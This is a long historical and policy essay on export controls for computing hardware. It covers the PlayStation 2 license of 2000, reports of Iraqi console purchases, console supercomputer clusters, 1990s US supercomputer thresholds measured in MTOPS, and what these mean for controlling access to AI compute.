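# Export Controls on Computing Chips: From Missile Guidance to Access to Compute for AI

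## What an export control is, and the claim to be tested

An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain places, buyers or uses. These laws cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Computers are dual-use, and governments have restricted exports of fast ones since the Cold War. In 2000, Sony's PlayStation 2 game console needed a Japanese export license because of its possible military use, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, because of the AI that large numbers of them can train and run.

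People who want governments to control AI through its hardware often compare chips with nuclear material. The comments on a 2017 forum post include a short case against that comparison. Benjamin Hoffman, writing as Benquo, published the post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that April on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. OpenAI was then a young nonprofit laboratory, and Hoffman described its main strategy as hiring top researchers, doing cutting-edge work on AI capabilities and publishing the results. He thought this was dangerous if the work had any bearing on superintelligence. He argued that a second strong laboratory made a race more likely with DeepMind, the London laboratory that led the field, and that open publication would help other groups catch up, including some less careful about safety.

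One reader defended openness with an analogy to nuclear reactors, writing that anyone with time and knowledge could build one at home and asking why nobody's home town had blown up. Others replied that the builder would be in federal prison before any fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) arrived, and that knowing in theory how to build a reactor is different from building one. Someone then asked how Hoffman's post was not doing the same thing with AI. A commenter answered that export limits on the PlayStation 2, which dated from a worry about cruise missiles, were long past, and that access to computing power is "cheap and unadversarial" in a way that access to fissile material is not.

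In that exchange, the claim supports Hoffman's worry about publication. A published reactor design is not enough to build a reactor, because the fuel is guarded. But if nobody guards the chips, a published AI method comes much closer to giving its readers the AI. If governments can make chips hard to get, they have some control over who builds advanced AI even after the methods are public, a consequence the thread did not discuss.

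A different objection, from one reply in the thread, was that high-performance computing is limited by power, so anyone with large enough needs will require fissile material after all, or a comparable source of energy. That is a fair point about cost and scale, but it barely weakens the case for the second adjective, because a data center operator buys electricity from a utility, which has no reason to treat the request as a threat.

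### What would make access adversarial

An item's price doesn't show whether anyone is trying to keep it from a buyer. A data center full of AI chips costs a fortune, yet a well-known American company can order one in public and announce the purchase to its shareholders. A small amount of a chemical used to make nerve agents may cost very little, but a stranger who asks for it should expect questions.

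The commenter left "unadversarial" undefined, so the claim needs a working definition before anyone can test it. Call access adversarial when the buyer must overcome, or hide from, someone who is trying to stop the purchase. Four questions bring this down to observable facts:

1. Do sellers refuse?
2. Does the attempt itself arouse suspicion?
3. Must the buyer hide who they are, or what they want the goods for?
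4. Does a state act to stop them?

The answer to all three questions is no for a student who orders a graphics card and yes, probably from the first letter, for a private person who writes to a supplier asking for weapons-grade uranium. Many cases fall in between. Suppose an American supplier applies openly for permission to ship chips to a foreign company and is refused. A state has stopped the purchase, and the supplier will now decline the order, but the company has hidden nothing and may not have aroused any particular suspicion. If the company then sets up a front company in a third country to place the order again, the answer to the third question also becomes yes.

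The answers also depend on who is buying. The same chip can be an ordinary purchase for a firm in Texas and a forbidden one for a firm in Beijing, so a single verdict on "access to compute" will usually leave out large differences between buyers. Access to fissile material varies less from buyer to buyer, since even lawful holders work under close supervision.

### How a license works

Suppose a manufacturer wants to ship a fast computer to a university abroad. Its staff must first classify the machine by comparing its specifications with the entries on a control list. These entries describe goods by technical properties. For computers, the property is typically some measure of speed, and the entry does not cover a machine below the threshold. Which computers are controlled therefore depends heavily on where the government sets the threshold and how quickly ordinary products reach it.

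If the machine is on the list, the restrictions depend on its destination, its end user (the person or organization that will have it) and its end use (what they will do with it). An exporter may need no license to ship the machine to an ally, need one for a neutral country, and have almost no chance of getting one for a rival. Within the same city, a university with a meteorology department and a university with a missile laboratory may want the same model. To tell them apart, officials and exporters rely on documents such as end-use certificates, in which the buyer states the purpose and commonly promises not to pass the goods on.

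In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates dual-use exports. It writes and enforces the rules, and decides license applications together with other departments. BIS also publishes the policy it will use to review applications. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open, while a presumption of denial means BIS will refuse unless the applicant can justify an exception. Many exporters facing a presumption of denial will not bother to apply.

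Japan's system follows much the same logic. *Overview of Japan's Export Controls* (Aoi, 2015) explains that anyone who intends to export specified goods must obtain a license from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The same applies to transferring specified technology to a foreign country or a foreign person, so a technical drawing can need a license just as a machine can. Since 2002 Japan has also had a "catch-all" control, at first for weapons of mass destruction, which covers goods that are not on the list. These goods need a license if the exporter has grounds to think they will help a weapons program, or if the ministry has told the exporter that a license is necessary. A catch-all rule focuses on the buyer rather than the goods. It is harder to obey than a list because judging a customer's intentions involves more guesswork than measuring a computer's speed.

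Companies do most of this work. According to Aoi, the ministry's licensing division has about one hundred officers, including those in regional offices, for all of Japan's controlled trade. Exporters classify their items themselves, screen each transaction and check the shipment before it leaves. The Japanese government pressed this duty on them after the Toshiba Machine affair of 1987, when it emerged that advanced machine tools had gone from Japan to the Soviet Union in breach of the rules. The government raised the penalties and ordered companies to set up internal compliance programs. So when a seller refuses a buyer, which is the first of the four tests, the company has often made that decision itself, with the penalties in mind and before any official has seen the order.

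A single country's refusal achieves little if another country sells the same goods. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on sales to the Communist bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Any member could block another's proposed sale of a listed item. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has more members. They agree on common control lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, which other members cannot veto.

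Two limits of export controls bear on the forum claim. First, they apply when something crosses a border or passes to a foreigner, so they do not restrict an American laboratory that buys American-designed chips for a building in Virginia. OpenAI, the subject of the original quarrel, was a domestic buyer. Second, Aoi lists public-domain technology and basic scientific research among the exemptions from Japanese licensing, and American rules also exempt published information. An export control would therefore affect exports of the hardware but not the research papers that worried Hoffman.

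### Compute, training and inference

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, without taking anything away from the original. Compute depends on physical machines. A chip can be in only one data center at a time, so customs officers can have some effect on where it goes.

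"Compute" can mean the number of operations a chip performs each second or the total number a job takes, and the two are easy to confuse. Both are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second and measure jobs in FLOP, much as they would measure a pump by its flow rate and a swimming pool by its volume.

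AI systems use compute at two stages. In *training*, a program adjusts the numerical weights of a model, often billions of them, by working through a very large body of data. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, as Sastry and colleagues note, and the compute it requires rises with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of passes over that data. In *inference*, the finished model is used, for example to answer a question or write code. One answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once for millions of users, and the total can become very large. A control on chips affects both stages, since the same hardware can usually do either job.

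Researchers have a rule of thumb for language models: training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens then needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

We can convert such a total into a number of chips using Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the 2020s. Its peak speed is just under 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No real job sustains that speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. At 40 percent utilization, a reasonable round figure for a large training run, an H100 performs just under 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Over a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

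By that conversion, a single H100 would need about five hundred years for the model above. Five thousand H100s would need a little over five weeks, if they were connected well enough to maintain the same utilization. This arithmetic qualifies the word "cheap". Almost anyone can get some compute by buying a card or renting a machine for an afternoon, as they could in 2017, but getting five thousand advanced chips into one place is an industrial purchase that sellers will notice.

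### A part for a weapon, or a stock of compute

Governments can control a chip for two different reasons. The older reason is to keep a component out of a weapon. A missile needs only one computer small and fast enough to guide it, so each one that gets through could be used in an adversary's missile, even if millions of the same model are used harmlessly in homes. This was the worry about the PlayStation 2.

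The newer reason for controlling chips is to limit how much computing an actor can assemble. A single chip hardly matters for this purpose. If an embargoed laboratory wanted fifty thousand H100s and obtains fifty, the control has mostly succeeded. Officials can accept some leakage if they know roughly how large it is. Success is a matter of degree, which also makes it harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how much compute the other side has and how much it would have had without the control.

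A cap on assembled compute can miss some specialized AI systems, which perform impressively in narrow fields on far less compute than the largest general models use. Sastry and colleagues say compute governance is not enough for small-scale uses that could pose major risks, such as specialized military AI. In practice, one set of rules may serve both reasons for control, because a government that fears a rival's AI in general will usually fear its weapons too.

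The forum commenter was right that an old export limit on a console is gone, but this is weak evidence about whether a control on large accumulations of chips would be needed, or would work. A government may stop caring whether a single console leaves the country, since anyone can buy one, and still care very much who is acquiring tens of thousands of chips.

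## Why the PlayStation 2 needed an export license in 2000

Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March 2000 and sold 980,000 in three days, according to The Independent's *Sony's Trojan Horse* (2000). The export rule already applied. According to a report in the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, relayed by the Dutch games site Gamer.nl, a notice on Sony's website said that Japan's trade law barred anyone from taking the console or its memory card out of the country without official consent.

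The wider press picked this up about six weeks later. On Sunday 16 April, the Japanese newspapers Mainichi and Asahi reported that the console needed a permit because of its possible military use, and foreign papers had the story by Monday. On Tuesday, the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, said his ministry had simplified the procedure. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quotes his explanation: "It is, after all, a general-purpose product."

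Reports disagree about whether the government added new controls in April. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) said the console needed a permit from early March because of its encryption, and faced further restrictions in April because its components might be suitable for weapons. But a ministry official told Reuters that the government had imposed the controls in March (Chang, 2000, *Sony*), and a spokeswoman for Sony's games subsidiary said the company had known of them since the launch. The official's confirmation is better evidence than Hong's one-paragraph news item, so most likely the existing controls were publicized in April and the paperwork was then reduced that month, with no new control added.

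### What the license required

Japan required a license to export the PlayStation 2, but it did not ban exports or declare the console a weapon, as retellings often claim. Out-Law, a legal news service, got both the category and the month wrong when it wrote that the authorities had classified the console as a military weapon at its launch in April. The Sony spokeswoman told Chang that the ministry had already given permission for exports to the United States and Europe, the markets Sony cared about, and company officials described the restrictions as little more than extra paperwork. The Los Angeles Times had quoted another Sony spokesman as saying only that the company expected a permit. The spokeswoman's statement probably deserves more weight because it is more specific and came from the part of Sony that made the console.

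Japan's licensing rules make her account easy to believe. Besides individual licenses, the ministry issues bulk licenses that each cover many shipments. According to Hirai's *暗号規制の歴史* (a history of encryption controls published by CISTEC, Japan's export-control information center), a general bulk license was available from June 1999 for exports of encryption products to Europe, the United States and other advanced countries. If Sony's license was of this kind, the company could ship millions of consoles without seeking approval for each shipment.

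The rule was more awkward for travelers and small traders. According to Mainichi figures cited by the Los Angeles Times, anyone exporting more than $472 worth of products with a military use needed a license, and a PlayStation 2 cost $376. A traveler could therefore take one console out of Japan without a license but needed a license for two, which cost $752. (Several copies of the Reuters report, including Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000), say that the limit applied to "more than two" consoles, which is an arithmetic error.) Exporting without the license could bring up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900, according to Asahi.

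A value limit spares officials from reviewing trivial shipments, and Aoi lists low-value goods among the standing exemptions from Japanese licensing, but it is poorly suited to guarding a missile component. If one console can guide one missile, twenty travelers carrying one each can supply twenty missiles without breaking the rule. From that autumn, anyone could also buy the console in American and European shops when it was in stock. The license requirement could still stop a bulk order sent directly from Japan to a hostile state. Make Tech Easier, a technology site, says that by May 2000 restrictions remained only on shipments to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The site published this long afterward and does not identify the reports it relied on, but a short list of excluded countries would fit what Sony said.

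So even in 2000, few buyers faced adversarial access to a PlayStation 2. A family in Ohio would answer no to all four questions that define it. A tourist leaving Tokyo with two consoles had to fill in a form, and somebody ordering a thousand for Baghdad would probably have had to lie about the order. The control that the commenter cited as an example of a lapsed one had inconvenienced almost no one.

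### Encryption or missiles

The public record of the case does not include the ministry's reasons for the controls. An official confirmed that the controls existed and when they began, and the minister said he had simplified them. The available explanations come from newspapers, unnamed industry sources quoted by the Kyodo news agency, and outside military analysts. Sony's spokesman declined to discuss military applications.

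Japan had reason to worry about civilian electronics in general. Reuters reported that South Korea had found Japanese civilian radar and communications equipment in a North Korean submarine that its forces sank in December 1998. In January 2000, Japanese police arrested two men on suspicion of shipping parts for anti-tank rocket launchers to Iran.

One explanation was that the console could process images from a missile's camera quickly enough to steer the missile, and analysts cited the American Tomahawk cruise missile as an example. The other was encryption, which Game Developer, a trade publication, gave as the ministry's reason for controlling both the console and the memory card. The Nikkei report mentioned MagicGate, which Sony used to protect copyrighted material on the card. Hirai explains that governments restrict encryption exports to keep adversaries from communicating in codes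 that the authorities cannot break.

The memory card suggests that the controls concerned encryption. It stored eight megabytes of data and did no image processing, so a worry about missile guidance would give no reason to control it. (The Independent explained the control by wrongly crediting the card with the console's fast graphics.) The dates also point to encryption. Sony's website notice, as Gamer.nl reproduced it, cited a legal change of 18 June 1999. According to Hirai, Japan introduced an exemption that same month for mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks the data, and longer keys are harder to guess. Products with longer keys still needed a license until December 2000, when Japan dropped the 64-bit limit. Hirai also mentions a Japanese game computer of March 2000 in this history, but doesn't name it or say how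 long its keys were.

Kyodo's industry sources said the ministry had designated the console and card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". Japan ordinarily uses this label for dual-use goods on the Wassenaar list, so it does not imply a finding about missiles. The list covers encryption equipment as well as fast computers, so the label fits either explanation.

Both may well be true. Make Tech Easier cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report of 18 April 2000 that treated the processor and the card's encryption as separate concerns. For the card, encryption is a much better explanation. For the console, missile guidance may have been a second legal ground, or analysts may have suggested it when journalists asked how a toy could have a military use.

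### How a missile matches images

A cruise missile flies like a small, pilotless aircraft. It tracks its position mainly by inertial navigation, in which instruments measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up from the launch point. Small errors accumulate, so after an hour's flight the missile may be far enough off course to miss a building. It therefore needs a way to check its position against the ground.

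Image matching is one way to do that. Before launch, planners load a reference picture of a place on the route, usually made from satellite photographs, with the exact coordinates of each point. When the missile should be over that place, its camera takes a picture of the ground. The computer simplifies the picture, often to plain black and white, and lays it over one corner of the reference. It counts how many pixels match, shifts the picture by one pixel, and counts again until it has tried every position. The best match shows where the missile is, and the autopilot corrects the course. The Tomahawk has used this method since the 1980s for the last part of its flight, after using radar to compare the height of the terrain with a stored map.

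A rough example shows how much computing this takes. Suppose the camera picture is 100 pixels on each side and the reference picture is 300. The smaller picture fits into the larger one in 201 × 201 positions, so a complete search needs

100 × 100 × 201 × 201 ≈ 4 × 10^8 comparisons.

In a 1999 technical briefing cited by Make Tech Easier, Sony rated the console's main processor at 6.2 billion operations per second. (On the scale that US rules now use for AI chips, the processor would score about 0.2, and an H100 scores nearly 16,000.) The search would take less than a tenth of a second at the rated speed and less than a second at a tenth of that speed, so the analysts were right that the console was fast enough.

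But much slower machines were also fast enough. When each pixel is only black or white, a computer can pack 32 of them into one number and compare them in a single step, which cuts the search to about 13 million steps, plus the counting. In 1991, nine years before the PlayStation 2 came out, the US Navy was firing Tomahawks at Iraq with electronics designed in the previous decade. An engineer who wanted this much speed in 2000 could have bought an ordinary desktop computer, which was far easier to program than a PlayStation 2.

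The Los Angeles Times described a different kind of guidance, in which a camera on the missile sends pictures to a remote station, where an operator steers the missile by sending signals back. Because a person recognizes the target, the missile needs a good radio link far more than a fast processor.

The console was also only partly suited to missile guidance. Its graphics chip turned descriptions of shapes into pictures, whereas a guidance system has to extract information from pictures. The vector units in the main processor, which did arithmetic on many numbers at once, would have been useful for matching camera images to reference pictures, but in April 2000 Sony had not yet given ordinary buyers a way to program them. A missile builder would also have needed to connect a camera and the flight controls, protect the hardware from vibration and heat, and obtain accurate reference pictures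 of the target area. Anyone who could do all that would have had little trouble finding another processor. A PlayStation 2 could have guided a missile, but denying a country the console would hardly have slowed its missile program.

### The report that Iraq was stockpiling consoles

Worry about military use returned in December 2000, when *Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's* (Farah, 2000), a story on the news and opinion site WorldNetDaily, cited a secret US Defense Intelligence Agency report. Buyers had supposedly acquired as many as 4,000 consoles in the United States and shipped them to Iraq within two or three months, and the FBI and the Customs Service were investigating. Farah's unnamed intelligence sources said Iraq could link the consoles into a crude supercomputer to calculate missile trajectories or help design nuclear weapons. One source passed on an expert's estimate that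 12 to 15 consoles could control a pilotless aircraft.

Farah also wrote that Iraq would want game consoles because United Nations sanctions barred it from buying computers but did not cover consoles. This is legally doubtful, because the Security Council's 1990 embargo prohibited nearly all sales to Iraq apart from medicine and food. In practice he may have been right, since customs officers look less closely at toys. He said that inspectors in Jordan and Turkey rarely opened shipments under 100 pounds. Each console weighed just over four pounds, so about two dozen would fit under that limit, and 4,000 would need some 170 parcels.

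Within days, NBC News reported a less alarming version of the story, based on government sources and summarized in *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations* (Dunne, 2000). An informant had warned Customs that a group with ties to Iraq was buying thousands of PlayStations from toy stores in Detroit. Investigators found that the group couldn't get the PlayStation 2, which was scarce that Christmas. It had bought 1,400 of the original PlayStation, a much weaker machine from 1994, and the investigators could not confirm that any had gone to Iraq.

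Sony called the reports unsubstantiated. Krebs (2000), in *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried*, also quoted Robert Majak, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration. Majak thought the console almost certainly exceeded the very low speed limit the United States then set for computers going to Iraq and a few other states. But desktop computers were faster and easier to find, and he assumed a government willing to break the law would look for something "much more powerful than a chip in a toy".

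Huffman (2000), in *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations*, found two more doubters. Eric Newhouse, who worked for a video game review site, said the console as sold could not link its processors with others, and that a powerful computer would calculate trajectories better. John Carey, a defense consultant, said Iraq's Soviet-era missiles were too inaccurate to be a threat, however sophisticated the computers. In Britain, Out-Law cited a source close to the intelligence services who said Iraq had no shortage of PC hardware anyway.

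No agency seems to have confirmed that the Iraqi military obtained any PlayStation 2s. Someone in Detroit may have been buying consoles for Iraq, perhaps only to resell them. The claim that 4,000 had arrived in Iraq for weapons work rests on one account of a secret document. The investigators' findings, as NBC reported them, did not support that claim.

### Clusters of consoles

The idea of building a supercomputer from game consoles was sound, though, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois publicly built one. NCSA's May 2003 announcement, *Playing the Supercomputer Game*, describes the project, which connected 70 PlayStation 2s through an ordinary Ethernet network. The researchers wanted to find out whether cheap consumer hardware could do scientific work, since the huge market for games was driving rapid improvement in graphics processors.

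By then Sony had released a kit that let owners run Linux on the console and program its vector units directly. Standard cluster software queued the jobs and passed messages between the consoles so that a single calculation could run across all of them. Newhouse had therefore been right about the console as sold, and Farah's sources had been right that consoles could be linked, given additional equipment and skilled staff. NCSA's director, Dan Reed, said that as far as his team knew, nobody else had tried to make the consoles work as one large Linux cluster.

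Of the 70 consoles, 65 did the computing, four let users log in and develop programs, and one was for testing software, according to Torrone's *Playstation 2 computational cluster*. The system cost a little over $50,000 at retail prices, and its builders believed it might reach half a trillion operations per second, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Linux Today's *NY Times/CNET News*. That is consistent with Sony's rating of 6.2 billion operations per second for each console, which comes to about 0.43 trillion for all 70. Memory was a tighter limit, since each console had only 32 megabytes and the 65 computing machines had about two gigabytes in total.

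The US military later did much the same thing with the PlayStation 3. In 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, completed the Condor Cluster, which combined 1,760 consoles with 168 graphics processors and cost about $2 million. The laboratory used it to process radar data and satellite images and to research pattern recognition and AI. The consoles were a cheap source of computing power because Sony priced them low and made its money on games. But in April 2010 a Sony software update removed the option to run Linux on the PlayStation 3, so the laboratory could no longer count on replacing a broken console with a new one.

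In both clusters, engineers linked many consoles into one computer rather than building a single console into a weapon. Seventy PlayStation 2s made a modest research machine, and a cluster that interested the Air Force took well over a thousand PlayStation 3s. That cluster, called Condor, had a peak speed of about 500 trillion operations per second, roughly half the 16-bit speed of a single H100.

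## Controls on supercomputers, and why their limits kept rising

When NCSA linked its PlayStations in 2003, the United States had been restricting exports of supercomputers for about two decades. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate sales to third countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that this worked until the middle or late 1980s. The machines were large, manufacturers built few of them, and owners needed prolonged help from the vendor, so it was hard to buy one secretly and keep it running. Then cheaper computers began to reach the same speeds, and officials repeatedly raised their limits.

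### The military uses

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, published two reports on these controls on 16 September 1998. One of them, *Export Controls* (1998), reports that the executive branch thought fast computers were important for four kinds of military work: nuclear weapons programs, cryptology (making and breaking codes), conventional weapons, and military operations such as missile defense.

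Much of this work is simulation. A program divides an airframe or a bomb into small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and motion change in each cell from one instant to the next. Halving the width of the cells produces eight times as many and usually requires halving the time steps too, so the work grows sixteenfold. Code-breaking can require just as much computation, because each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible key.

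A Department of Energy study of June 1998, summarized by GAO, found that how much a faster computer helps a nuclear weapons designer depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on having good data from real nuclear tests. China stood to gain most from faster computers, particularly if a treaty ended all testing. India and Pakistan, which had tested weapons that May, might now make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit in which the controls measured speed). A country working on its first, simple bomb needed only personal computers.

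### How the tiers of 1996 sorted buyers

In January 1996 the Commerce Department put every foreign country into one of four tiers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists the criteria: whether the country kept to nonproliferation agreements, its relations with the United States, and the risk that it would pass the computers on or divert them.

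- **Tier 1** included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Exporters needed no license.
- **Tier 2** included South America, much of Southeast Asia and South Africa. Exporters needed a license above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3** had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
- **Tier 4** included Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and exports there were in effect forbidden.

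For machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, sellers to tier 3 countries judged for themselves whether the buyer was civilian, and therefore whether they needed a license. In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that his ministry had obtained several computers from Silicon Graphics, a California manufacturer, for a nuclear weapons laboratory. Press reports put them at about 4,500 MTOPS, a speed that required a license for this buyer but not for a civilian one. The company's head said that Russian officials had described the purpose as environmental science. But critics pointed out, Johnston reports, that a 1995 Commerce Department handbook listed the buyer as a nuclear weapons design facility. If the company's account is right, this was adversarial access, because the laboratory had to hide what it wanted the machines for, although a simple lie about their purpose was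 enough to evade the control.

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

### Counting in MTOPS

Since 1991 the Commerce Department had scored computers by their composite theoretical performance (CTP). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), gives the method in three steps.

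The exporter starts with each computing element, a unit that does arithmetic or logic, and finds its effective rate *R* in millions of operations per second. For floating-point arithmetic,

R = the larger of 1/t(add) and 1/t(multiply),

where *t* is the time for one operation in microseconds. Whole-number additions count for only a third as much.

The next step adjusts for word length *WL*, the number of bits in each number:

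TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96.

*L* is 1 at 64 bits, so the rate counts in full. *L* is 2/3 at 32 bits and 1/2 at 16 bits. The result, *TP*, is the theoretical performance of one element.

Finally the exporter adds up the elements, the fastest first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ.

The coefficients *C* are discounts, because processors working together lose time passing data to one another. In a large machine whose processors have separate memories, *C* is at most 0.75 up to the 32nd element and falls in stages to 0.30 beyond the 256th. Slow connections reduce *C* further.

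Sony rated the PlayStation 2 at 6.2 billion 32-bit operations per second. Counting every operation in full gives 6,200 × 2/3, or about 4,100 MTOPS. The rule discounts every element after the first by a quarter, so the true score lies between 3,100 and 4,100. It was probably near 3,300, since no single element supplied more than about a quarter of the total. The rule also ignores hardware that only drives a display, which arguably excludes one of the console's two vector units, because it mostly served the graphics chip. Without that unit, the score is still about 1,700.

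The 1994 rule defined a supercomputer as any computer of 1,500 MTOPS or more. Six years later a game console passed that mark, on the likeliest estimate by a factor of two. (Japanese officials told GAO in 1998 that Japan controlled computers above 2,000 MTOPS to some destinations, so if that level still applied in March 2000, speed alone could have brought the console under Japan's license requirement.)

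### Three kinds of limit

Controls in this period used three numbers that accounts often confuse. The definition of a supercomputer determined which machines fell under the special safeguards agreed with Japan. The license-free limits, which differed by tier after 1996, determined when an American exporter had to apply for a license. The multilateral level was the limit on the common list of CoCom and later of the Wassenaar Arrangement. A blank in the table means that the measure in that row did not set that kind of limit, or that the records used here do not give it. All figures are in MTOPS except in the last two rows.

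| Date | Legal source | Definition of a supercomputer | License-free limit, tier 2 | License-free limit, tier 3 | Multilateral level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Commerce Department definition | 195 | | | |
| February 1994 | Bureau of Export Administration rule of 24 February | 1,500 | | | 260 (CoCom) |
| January 1996 | Commerce rule of 25 January | | 10,000 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | |
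| July 1999 | President's announcement | | 20,000 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | |
| March 2000 | Commerce rule of 10 March | | 30,000 or 33,000 | 20,000 civilian | |
| October 2000 | Commerce rule of 13 October, announced in August | | 45,000 | 28,000 for all buyers | |
| December 2000 | Wassenaar plenary meeting | | | | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Presidential directive | | none (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 | |
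| March 2002 | President's decision of 2 January | | | 190,000 | |
| December 2005 | Wassenaar plenary meeting | | | | 190,000 MTOPS gives way to a new unit |
| April 2006 | Commerce rule | | | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS |

McLoughlin and Fergusson give both figures for tier 2 in early 2000 without explaining the difference.

The increase from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS shows how the confusion arises. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced a new definition of 2,000 MTOPS, which some accounts treat as law, but the rule that followed set the level at 1,500. Johnston credits the lower figure to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, while McLoughlin and Fergusson say that Japan protested and would not go above 1,500. The text of the rule supports the second explanation. It describes 1,500 as the level agreed with "our partner in the supercomputer regime"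 and says that the United States was still seeking 2,000.

### When a limit makes sense

The 1996 limits drew on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Stanford University. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) examined whether any limit could be justified and, if so, at what level. Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998).

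Their test has three premises. First, there must be important national security problems that nobody can solve without high-performance computers, except in badly degraded form. Second, some country of concern must have the scientists and the military means to pursue those problems. Third, the computers must have features that make them controllable.

A useful limit on computer speed has to fall between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the highest performance that foreign buyers can get freely, whatever the law says. The ceiling is the performance that some important military use requires. A limit below the floor burdens exporters without stopping anyone, and one above the ceiling fails to prevent the military use. If the floor rises past the ceiling, no limit can usefully control that use.

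In 1995 there was already little room between the lowest limit that was practical to enforce and the computing power that important national security programs used. According to GAO's summary of the study, controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would have been too expensive and less and less effective over time. Important national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. The government set the civilian limit for tier 3 countries at 7,000, the lowest level that was practical to control.

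The floor then rose with every new generation of processors, while the work that a given calculation needed stayed the same. The designers of the F-22 fighter, for example, used a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and by the end of the decade an engineer could buy that much speed in a shop. More demanding uses remained above the floor, so officials could raise the limit and still protect those. But each increase gave up a few more of the old uses, and nobody knew how many mattered. The second premise went largely untested, because the US government was not systematically gathering the information that the 1998 study needed to establish which countries could use such computers for which purposes.

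### Ordinary processors overtake the limits

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market microprocessor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, about the same as a PlayStation 2. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials expected a chip of 6,100 MTOPS that fall and widely sold eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001. The President therefore set the tier 3 limit at 28,000, just above the expected score of those computers. In January 2001 he raised it to 85,000. A year later the next administration raised it to 190,000, reportedly because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would reach that score.

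The tier 3 limit for civilian buyers rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in just over six years, doubling about every fifteen months. New desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, several times the score that defined a supercomputer in 1994.

The law made it hard for the limits to keep up with new computers. Under the 1997 statute, a higher threshold for advance notices took effect only 180 days after the President justified it to Congress. A Sun Microsystems executive had testified in 1994 that his company's products had an average life of 18 months. *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter in the Commerce Department's report on its foreign policy controls, promised a review every six months so that mass-market machines would stay free of controls. It also acknowledged that enforcement became harder once many suppliers made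 a product cheaply.

Officials chose when to raise the limits and by how much, so technical progress only partly explains the increases. Johnston describes years of lobbying by computer companies, which had support in the White House and Congress. The pro-trade Council on Competitiveness claimed that the remaining controls cost American firms $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. In his account, the 1993 and 1995 increases resulted as much from pressure for trade as from advances in technology.

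### What the auditors found in 1998

The 1998 reports give this reading some support. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Japanese, German and British manufacturers worked under similar controls, and only the German manufacturer had confirmed a few sales to tier 3 countries. China had built machines that American officials put at about 2,500 MTOPS, and India had built some at about 2,000, but both countries built only small numbers and relied on American technology. One Energy Department official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

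The companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), criticized the basis of the 1996 decision. It found that the Stanford study lacked evidence that exports of fast computers could not be controlled, and had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers militarily. The government had assessed such uses only for nuclear weapons.

The Commerce Department replied that foreign supply was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in globalized markets. It said that many military tasks ran well enough on computers whose export nobody could control, and that computing was not a "choke point" for making weapons. When GAO asked for the research behind this, the department cited only the 1995 Stanford study. GAO also noted that the Defense Department listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare.

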